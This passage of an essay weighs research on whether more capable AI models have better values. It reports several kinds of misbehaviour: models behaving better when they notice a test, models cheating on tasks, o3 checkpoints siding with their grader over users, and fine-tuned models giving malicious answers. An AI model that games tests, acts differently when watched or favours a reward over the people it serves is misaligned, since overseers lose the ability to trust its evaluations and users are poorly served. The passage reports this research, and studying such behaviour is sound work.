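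Effort doesn't always improve every measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of what was then the company's most capable model, reports mixed results on its standard safety tests compared with Mythos 5. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because incidents in security tests had made it less certain.

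Another problem is that a more capable model may be better at noticing when it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice describes tempting models with an easy shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7 per cent. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

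If the result holds up, conduct scores will tend to overstate how well the most capable models behave outside tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43 per cent of its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected its behaviour, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't estimate whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse. Villagers in Katete are less likely to be misled in this way, because a child would struggle to keep up a performance in front of the neighbours for ten years.

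Cheating can also distort the measurement of ability. In Kouremetis's study, models with no warning against cheating passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but solved only 26.1 per cent honestly. Some models' scores were up to five times too high. A researcher who relied on the pass rates would overestimate the ability of the worst cheats, and might conclude that ability makes models dishonest. This error is in the opposite direction from the others, and we don't know which is larger.

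The best way to separate ability from effort would be to make a model more capable without trying to improve its conduct. Højmark and colleagues came close to this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training and used reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards a model for good results. They then taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

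So more training, on its own, did not make the model more loyal to the people it was supposed to serve. This is the most direct evidence against one reading of *nzelu*, that intelligence and responsibility regularly go together in AI, though it comes from one model. The later versions had also had more practice at earning rewards, and this practice, rather than greater ability, may have made them try to satisfy the grader.

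### Values and abilities that models learn together

Training a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves in general. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions about other topics, the trained model then gave malicious or otherwise alarming answers about a fifth of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to those questions.

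The same code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class. Without that request, the model apparently learned both to write bad code and to act like someone who would slip it to an unsuspecting person. Such a person might well give bad advice too.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, later produced the effect by training models, even very small ones, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sporting advice. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that training on contaminated data can trigger dishonesty across domains. Faisal mentions Anthropic research published in August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct.

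These results count against the idea that a goal is like a separate file, which a programmer can swap without changing anything else. They give some support to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, which holds that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge. But they don't show that ability brings good values. Betley's model learned bad conduct through the same process by which models learn good conduct, and it could still write code, which suggests that someone could deliberately train a system to be both capable and malicious.

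Mazeika and colleagues (2025) studied values more directly in *Utility Engineering*. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving an endangered species, and checked whether a single scale of value could account for all the choices. In their analysis, each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*), and the probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

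Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²)),

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If the average utilities are 1 and 0 and both spreads are 0.5, the fraction is about 1.41, and the model should choose *x* about 92 per cent of the time. A model whose choices contradicted one another, preferring *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, would fit the formula badly however anyone set the utilities.

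The choices of more capable models fitted better, and these models also had more similar preferences to one another. This resembles the convergence that Armstrong argued against, but it could have happened regardless of intelligence, because most language models learn from much the same text and go through similar training. The values they shared were also not especially good. Some models, for example, valued people's lives unequally depending on their country. And because the models were only made to choose between short descriptions, we can't be sure that they would act on these preferences.

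If greater ability doesn't produce good values, developers have to teach them, and the evidence on how well this works is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misconduct on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from resisting temptation. It also helped to train the models on Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on cases much like the test raised the test score but did not improve the models' behaviour in separate audits.

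A model's understanding of why an act is wrong may carry over to new situations better than a habit of avoiding it. This is some of the best evidence for a link between understanding and conduct in machines. But the models already had this understanding before the training, since they could discuss ethics, and the developers had to deliberately connect it to the models' behavior.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gives a less encouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He writes that alignment training, which aims to give a model good goals and conduct, "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It is puzzling that a few thousand lines of bad code can change how a model behaves in general when so much good training does not. The contrast may be partly due to researchers publishing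 the cases in which the effects of training spread surprisingly far. Until they can predict which lessons will spread, the fact that models learn values and abilities together gives little assurance about which values a more capable model will have.

### What people expect of cleverer machines

People might expect a cleverer machine to be kinder whether or not it is. The closest psychological research is about which mental capacities people attribute to different beings. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Gray, Gray and Wegner had more than 2,000 people compare characters that included a baby, a dog, God and a sociable robot. They found two factors in the ratings, which they called experience and agency. Experience included capacities such as feeling pain and hunger. Agency included planning, memory and self-control, but also telling right from wrong.

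Characters that seemed good at planning thus also seemed good at telling right from wrong. This may reflect a concept that joins ability to responsibility among people who answered in English. They may not have expected a better planner to be kinder, since a being that can tell right from wrong can still choose wrong. Most of the characters were people or animals, so the pattern might not hold for machines.

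In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), Ge and colleagues found that Chinese participants thought it less important to control AI than European Americans did, and more important to feel connected to it. Someone who expected an intelligent machine to be considerate would have less reason to want control over it, so the finding fits the idea that Chinese people expect this more often. But the finding is about what people want from AI, which isn't necessarily what they expect of it. It also fits many other explanations, such as different experiences with technology or different views of what makes a good relationship.

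No well-known study directly tests whether people expect a more intelligent machine to have better goals, or whether the answer differs between, say, Zambia, Taiwan and the United States. A researcher could describe two machines that differ only in how well they predict, plan and solve problems, then ask people which would be more likely to keep a promise if nobody could punish it for breaking it. The description would have to avoid the local word for "intelligent", since a word like *nzelu* might itself suggest the answer.
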